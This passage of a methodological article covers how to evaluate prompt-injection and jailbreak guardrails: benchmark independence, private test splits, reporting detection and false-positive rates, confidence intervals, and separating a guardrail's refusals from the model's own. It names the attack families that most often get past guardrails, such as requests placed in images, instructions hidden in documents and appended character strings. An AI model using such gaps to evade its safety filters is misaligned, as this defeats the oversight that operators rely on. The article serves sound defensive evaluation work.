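A builder can publish half of the benchmark for inspection and keep the other half private for scoring. If the builder splits the benchmark at random, except for keeping copies of the same text in the same half, a guardrail that does clearly better on the public half was probably trained on that half. With 500 attacks in each half and a detection rate around 90%, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be hard to explain by chance.

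Readers can't see the private half, so they need some assurance that the builder won't quietly change it. A checksum, which is a short string calculated from a file, helps because changing even one character of the file gives a different string. Shire and Kim froze their public datasets and published a checksum for each. A builder could do the same for private items by publishing the checksum before the first test and the items after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that the items hadn't changed.

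To test a hosted product, the tester has to send the private items to the vendor's servers, and the vendor could store them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester may have no way to check whether the vendor complies. It is safest to treat every item sent to a vendor as partly exposed and to replace some of these items each year.

Thresholds need to be frozen before testing because even an honest procedure can produce very different ones. Shire and Kim fixed theirs on separate validation data before running the stress tests. The threshold for one model, DeBERTa, ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. With that much variation, a developer who picked a threshold after seeing the test results would have plenty of room to improve the score.

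When a benchmark becomes easy, it stops separating good guardrails from very good ones. In a SecureIQLab test of 12 cloud products that protect web applications, nine got 100% for blocking prompt injections, while the lowest score was 35%. The test could identify the weak product, but not the best of the nine. (SecureIQLab reported these scores separately and left them out of the products' overall security score.)

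Once items are replaced, scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. The average overall score in SecureIQLab's web tests rose from 74.51% in version 4.0 to 86.80% in version 5.0, but SecureIQLab notes that the vendors differed, so the rise doesn't show that products improved by 12 points. A builder can link two versions by running an unchanged guardrail on both. If it scores 90% on the old version and 82% on the new one, the new version is about eight points harder for it. A successor that scores 86% on the new version has improved by roughly four points over that 82%, even though its score is lower than the old 90%.

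### A testing laboratory's plan

SecureIQLab is a member of AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, and wrote its 2026 plan so that it would comply with AMTSO's standard. The standard requires the laboratory to notify vendors, treat all products equally, and disclose its funding and any conflicts of interest. These rules make it harder to favour one vendor, but they don't ensure that the attacks resemble those an operator will face.

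The plan lists 18 candidate products from companies such as Cloudflare, Google and Palo Alto Networks. It has 24 attack scenarios, from direct prompt injection to poisoned documents, and eight harmless scenarios that test for false positives. The harmless scenarios are well chosen and include malicious text that a user quotes for analysis, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, and very long documents to summarize. Guardrails for MCP are out of scope, so MCP-Guard wouldn't qualify.

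Every product runs at its vendor's recommended default settings, without custom rules, which limits tuning. Vendors then have two weeks to dispute the results, and the laboratory repeats tests only after confirmed configuration errors. The dispute period is fair to vendors, but they may need to see failed cases to dispute them, which can expose private items.

SecureIQLab makes the attack families public before testing, but not their shares. It plans to weight the results by "risk impact and enterprise relevance", but its plan doesn't give the weights. The score also combines blocking with logging. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it only blocks, 25% for one that it only logs, and 0% for one that it neither blocks nor logs. A product that blocks 80% of attacks and logs none would score 60%, while one that blocks 60% and logs every attack would score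 70%, although it lets twice as many through. Security staff may well prefer the second product, but anyone looking for a detection rate needs the underlying counts.

SecureIQLab (2026) stated in its announcement that it funds the whole test itself and that vendors have no influence on the methods or results. But the plan lets vendors buy the right to use the results in their marketing. A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy that right, so the laboratory has some incentive to set a test that many products do well on. Nine of the 12 scores in the web test were perfect, which is consistent with this incentive but also with those products having become good at blocking common injections.

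SecureIQLab lets a vendor withdraw a product if it is out of scope or not yet on general sale, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication wouldn't serve the public interest. It lists a product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published", which is better than silently omitting it. But the public-interest ground is vague enough that it could be used to withhold an embarrassing result.

The announcement calls the plan the first independent methodology for validating AI security products. That claim seems too strong, because Mariaccia and colleagues had published an independent test of several such products in 2025. The plan refers to predefined test cases, but SecureIQLab (2026) describes AI agents that create and adapt scenarios during testing and learn from each one, so it is unclear how fixed the attacks will be. Adaptation makes a test harder to prepare for, but two products could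 face different attacks, in which case their scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

*SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), AMTSO's public register entry for the test, lists a publication date of 20 July 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early October, so only the design can be judged.

### How much independence helps

The evidence on guardrails is indirect. Neither BeaverDam's large advantage on its own benchmark nor the drop on held-out datasets in Fomin's study isolates the effect of who built the test set. *PIDS-Bench* comes closest because it tested the same detectors on curated and outside harmless texts, but the two groups of text differed in structure as well as origin.

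A developer could easily test the effect of authorship by giving the same policy and mix of attack families to two groups of writers, one that had worked on the guardrail and one that knew nothing about it. Each group would write 500 attacks, and a third group would label all of them without knowing who wrote them. The difference between the guardrail's detection rates on the two sets would estimate the effect. At detection rates near 90%, the margin of error for that difference would be just under four points, or more if each writer's attacks resemble one another. No guardrail developer seems to have published such an experiment.

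A benchmark probably gains the most independence when outsiders supply the texts. The developer can cheaply fix the shares, hide the guardrail's decisions from labellers and freeze the threshold, but these precautions don't produce attacks that the developer never thought of. *PIDS-Bench* also suggests that training on more home-made examples may not prepare a guardrail for outside ones. If the budget covers only one outside contribution, new attacks and harmless texts are probably a better use of it than a supervisor who checks the existing set.

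Independence doesn't guarantee quality, though. Outsiders can misread a policy even if they have no stake in the result, and the refund request in Young's test shows how a questionable label can lower a guardrail's score. Some outsiders do have a stake, because they sell a rival product or because alarming findings attract attention. A careful co-developed benchmark with clear labels can be more useful to an operator than an independent one based on the wrong policy.

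The main reason to keep some items private is that public items eventually enter training data, but outsiders can't find duplicates, shortcuts or wrong labels in items they can't read. A checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed, not that its items are sound. The builder can let an auditor with no product of their own read a random sample of the private items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. If the auditor finds no errors in 200 items, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%.

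A fixed test set, even an independent one, does not measure how well a guardrail holds up against attackers who study its decisions and adapt their attacks.

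## How to report and read a detection rate

A developer who can't remove a bias from a test set can still give readers enough information to account for it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş end their audit of CASCADE with a ten-item checklist for this purpose. None of the items requires a new experiment, so most developers could complete the checklist from records they already have.

### What a developer should report

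Two of the ten items concern decisions. The developer should state which outcomes count as a detection, since CASCADE's rate was 94.77% or 0.80% depending on that choice. The developer should also report the share of requests sent to a person and the precision of the denials.

The developer should break down the test set results by where the items came from and run a baseline that is given only the wrappers or templates. The developer should also link each altered item to its original, compare the guardrail's decisions on the two, and recalculate the rates without duplicates or texts that the guardrail already had.

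The other four items concern the guardrail itself. The developer should show that each stage received the kind of input it was designed for and that the versions being compared share their parts. The developer should say whether earlier requests can change later decisions, release the score and threshold behind every decision, and name the data used to choose the thresholds. These items come from faults in CASCADE's evaluation. For example, the filter that read only the first 100 characters of each request was designed for tool responses, and the test set had none.

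The checklist does not cover confidence intervals, results on outside data, who wrote the test, which attack families it includes or how difficult its harmless items are. The CASCADE paper does give intervals and rates by attack category, and it lists the lack of held-out data and outside detectors among its limitations. The checklist may omit outside tests because they require a new experiment. The list below combines the checklist's main points with the missing ones.

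| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks, harmless items and labels, and what they knew about the guardrail | The test and the guardrail may have the same blind spots |
| Any sources shared with training data, reference texts or prompts | A high rate may come from familiarity |
| The number of attacks and the detection rate for each family, including families with no attacks | Readers can apply their own mix and see what is missing |
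| Where the harmless items came from, with a false-positive rate for each source | Easy items allow a low threshold |
| The threshold, the data that set it, both rates at that threshold, and the versions tested | A detection rate means little without its operating point |
| What counts as a detection, and how many requests go to a person | A system that refers everything can look like a good detector |
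| Counts and an interval for every rate | Readers can tell a measurement from a handful of examples |
| Both rates on at least one outside test set, at the same threshold | The developer's own items can't show how the guardrail does on anyone else's |

Detection rates for each family of attacks matter because an average can hide a family that the guardrail almost never catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on twelve families of jailbreaks, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. When MTK used the activations of Llama 3, its average detection rate was 74.2%. It caught 95.6% of the attacks in one family, AutoDAN, but only one of the 500 in another, SAA, which appends a string of characters to the request.

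The average false-positive rate can be just as misleading. Shire and Kim found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged 21.6% of their harmless texts that resemble injections, but the rate was 8.3% for texts from outside collections and 41.0% for texts they had curated themselves. Llama Guard 3 had the opposite pattern, flagging 23.7% of the outside texts and 9.7% of the curated ones.

A developer whose guardrail screens tool outputs should also report how many harmless tasks it would block. Liu found that ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. An AgentDojo task involves between three and four tool outputs on average, and a single false alarm stops it, so the classifier would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

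Developers often don't report the operating point. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned documents, which attackers plant where an LLM will look up information. Twelve did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

An AUC can't replace the detection rate. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as clean ones. At its usual threshold, a filter they had built missed none of the poisoned documents before padding and 98.6% after, although its AUC was still 0.953. When they reset the threshold to flag 5% of clean documents, the filter missed 32.1% of the padded ones.

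Reporting the detection and false-positive rates at only one threshold may not be enough. On Llama 2, MTK's detection rate for SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Readers can see such jumps if the developer publishes both rates at several thresholds.

A developer with several test sets should use the same threshold on all of them. Goehausen and Sousa do this for the 16 benchmarks in their vendor preprint. To compare their detector with a rival, they reset their detector's threshold so that its false-positive rate matches the rival's published rate. This comparison is fair only if both rates come from equally difficult harmless texts.

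A report on a guardrail that reads a model's activations also needs to state the exact version of that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens when developers update the model but keep the guardrail and its threshold. It counts the guardrail as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

### Intervals for small families

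CASCADE's test set has 31 attack types, but two of them account for 3,393 of the 3,479 attacks, and 15 types have a single attack each. The labels can also conflict. The detection rate for "tool shadowing" is 0% by the category field, which has one such attack, and 100% by the attack-type field, which has five.

A confidence interval shows how little these rates mean. If a guardrail catches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attacks, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

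$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For zero out of one, the interval is 0% to 79%. For five out of five, it is 57% to 100%.

The more familiar confidence interval formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable for small samples. For any perfect score, even five out of five, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

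For a perfect score, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. For a guardrail that catches 40 out of 40 attacks, the lower end is about 91.2%. To raise it to 99%, the guardrail would have to catch about 380 attacks without a miss.

Some statistics are better left out when the numbers are small. Biswas does not estimate how confidently a detector misses attacks when it misses fewer than ten. A developer can likewise omit percentages for tiny families and print "1 of 1" instead.

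The confidence interval around a detection rate accounts for sampling error but not for benchmark bias. If a team discarded the hardest attacks before testing, an interval calculated from the remaining ones will be just as narrow but too high. If many of the attacks share templates, the interval will also be too narrow unless the developer resamples whole groups of related attacks, as in the CASCADE audit.

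### Reading a claim of 96%

Suppose a developer advertises a guardrail that "detects 96% of attacks with 1% false positives", based on 1,000 attacks and 2,000 harmless chat messages. An operator wants to use it for an assistant that reads documents. The counts for each family come from the developer's report, and the last column is the operator's estimate. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack family | Attacks tested | Caught | Detection rate | Share of attacks the operator expects |
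|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your instructions" | 700 | 686 | 98% | 20% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 200 | 192 | 96% | 15% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 60 | 42 | 70% | 30% |
| Encoded instructions | 40 | 40 | 100% | 5% |
| Attacks over several turns | 0 | – | unknown | 30% |
| Overall | 1,000 | 960 | 96% | 100% |

The operator should first check that a "detection" means a block, not a referral to a person. If so, 960 out of 1,000 accurately describes the test result, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 94.6% to 97.0%.

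The test has no attacks over several turns, though, and the operator expects these to make up 30% of the total. Let $u$ be the share of expected attacks from untested families, and $r$ the detection rate on the rest. The guardrail may miss every attack from the untested families or catch them all, so its overall rate lies between

$$(1-u)\,r \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,r + u.$$

With $r$ = 96% and $u$ = 30%, the range is 67.2% to 97.2%. Its width is always $u$, however well the guardrail does on the attacks in the test.

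Using 96% for $r$ assumes that the tested families will arrive in the developer's proportions, but the operator expects far more hidden instructions. Multiplying each tested family's rate by its expected share and adding the results gives

$$0.20 \times 98\% + 0.15 \times 96\% + 0.30 \times 70\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 60\%.$$

These families make up 70% of the expected attacks, so $r$ is really about 86% and the overall rate is between 60% and 90%. The advertised 96% is now outside that range.

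Sampling error widens the range a little. The 70% rate for hidden instructions comes from only 60 attacks, and its interval is 57% to 80%. At a weight of 30%, this uncertainty alone extends the range to about 56% to 93%. The perfect score on encoded instructions is also uncertain, but this hardly matters because its weight is 5%.

The operator's shares are guesses, so it makes sense to try others. Moving ten points of weight from "ignore your instructions" attacks to hidden instructions lowers both ends of the range by 2.8 points. Attackers may make a similar shift once they notice which attacks get through.

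More testing should go to the attack families whose detection rates are most uncertain. If outsiders write 100 multi-turn attacks and the guardrail catches 20, the interval for that family's detection rate becomes 13% to 29%. The operator's overall estimate becomes 66%, and uncertainty about this family gives it a range of about five points instead of 30. Testing another thousand variations on "ignore your instructions" would barely change the estimate.

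All of this still assumes that, within each family, the attacks the operator sees will be as easy to detect as the developer's. If the detection rate on fresh attacks is eight points lower in every tested family, the original range of 60% to 90% falls to about 54% to 84%.

The false-positive rate needs the same scrutiny, because it was measured on chat messages and this assistant reads documents. Even if the 1% rate holds for documents, a task that involves five of them has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent.

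### How much of a refusal rate belongs to the guardrail

Some evaluations report how often a protected system refuses harmful requests, but this is not the guardrail's detection rate, because the main model also refuses many requests by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the main model's and found that the guardrail's share depends heavily on what the guardrail could read during the test.

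In the tests, WildGuard screened requests to two models that accept text and images, InternVL3 and Pixtral. Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. When WildGuard blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the model never answers, so any response that exactly matches this message is a WildGuard refusal. An LLM judge identified the model's own refusals among the other responses. In two of the three settings, the attacker disguised the request as a code-completion task or as formal logic.

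| What WildGuard read | Refusals by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two settings can occur in real use, because a deployed guardrail has no access to the request behind the disguise. But an evaluator can create the third by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that one widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions of each request in the same record without marking which is which, so a tester can easily give the guardrail the wrong one. They don't show that this has inflated anyone else's published results.

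The mistake makes a large difference. WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the plain request, depending on the model and the disguise, but by only 9 to 20 points when given the text the attacker actually sent. SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewords the input several times and takes a majority vote, did about equally well in both settings.

The 0% has a different cause. WildGuard reads only text, so a request inside an image never reaches it. In another test with undisguised requests, it blocked all 100 as text and none as images. It also flagged no harmless images, which confirms that it could not read images at all and was not just bad at judging them.

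A refusal rate can hide the fact that a guardrail can't read images. InternVL3 with a text-only guardrail refused 91 out of 100 requests placed in images, and with a guardrail that also reads images it refused all 100. The text-only guardrail produced none of those refusals, while the other produced 99. The difference was obvious with Pixtral, which complies with many more of these requests. Attacks in images succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% and 61% behind two text-only guardrails, and 2% behind the one that reads images.

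Zhang and colleagues point out that the guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. On InternVL3 with the code disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 attacks, but successful attacks fell by only 9, from 57 to 48. Most of the blocked attacks would probably have failed anyway. A developer who wants to claim a safety benefit should therefore report attack success with and without the guardrail, alongside the detection rate.

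The pattern held in 20 further combinations for which Zhang and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance. The main comparison covers only one guardrail and two fairly small models, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other systems. Developers of other systems should still save the exact input that the guardrail received for each test item and check that it matches what the attacker sent.

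### What a co-developed benchmark is good for

A developer's own benchmark works well for regression testing, which means checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The developer tests the old and new versions of the guardrail on the same items, so much of the bias affects both versions equally.

Tehabsim and colleagues show why such checks are necessary. MTK compares each prompt with a set of reference texts. On Llama 3, replacing some of these texts with ones resembling SAA attacks raised the detection rate for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the other families' average from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of SAA. The attacks included in MTK's own release were enough to reveal this problem.

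Developers should compare decisions item by item, because a better total can hide new misses. CASCADE's full pipeline caught 1,223 attacks that the separate pattern engine missed, but it missed 50 that the engine caught, for a net gain of 1,173. If the developers then write a rule for each of those 50 attacks, the benchmark will still reveal later regressions, but it will become a poor measure of improvement.

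A co-developed benchmark can also show that a guardrail covers the threat its developer says it covers. If the developer says it catches SQL injection in tool descriptions, a good result on 128 varied examples is real evidence for that claim, though it is little evidence about other attacks. A bad result is even more informative, because most biases in a developer's own test raise the detection rate. A low rate there is a good reason to expect poor detection elsewhere.

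The table shows what a reader can conclude from a high detection rate on each kind of test, assuming the false-positive rate is acceptable and the labels are sound.

| Source of the rate | What a reader may conclude | What the rate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Co-developed test | The guardrail catches known forms of the attacks it is meant to stop | Its rate on other people's attacks, and any lead over rivals |
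| Held-out dataset | What it learned carries over to at least one other source | Its rate on other sources, and whether the developer knew the dataset while designing it |
| Outside test | It catches attacks that its developer did not write, in the families tested | Whether it trained on the items, if they were already public |
| Private outside test | The same, with little chance that it trained on the items | Errors in items that readers can't inspect, and attackers who adapt |
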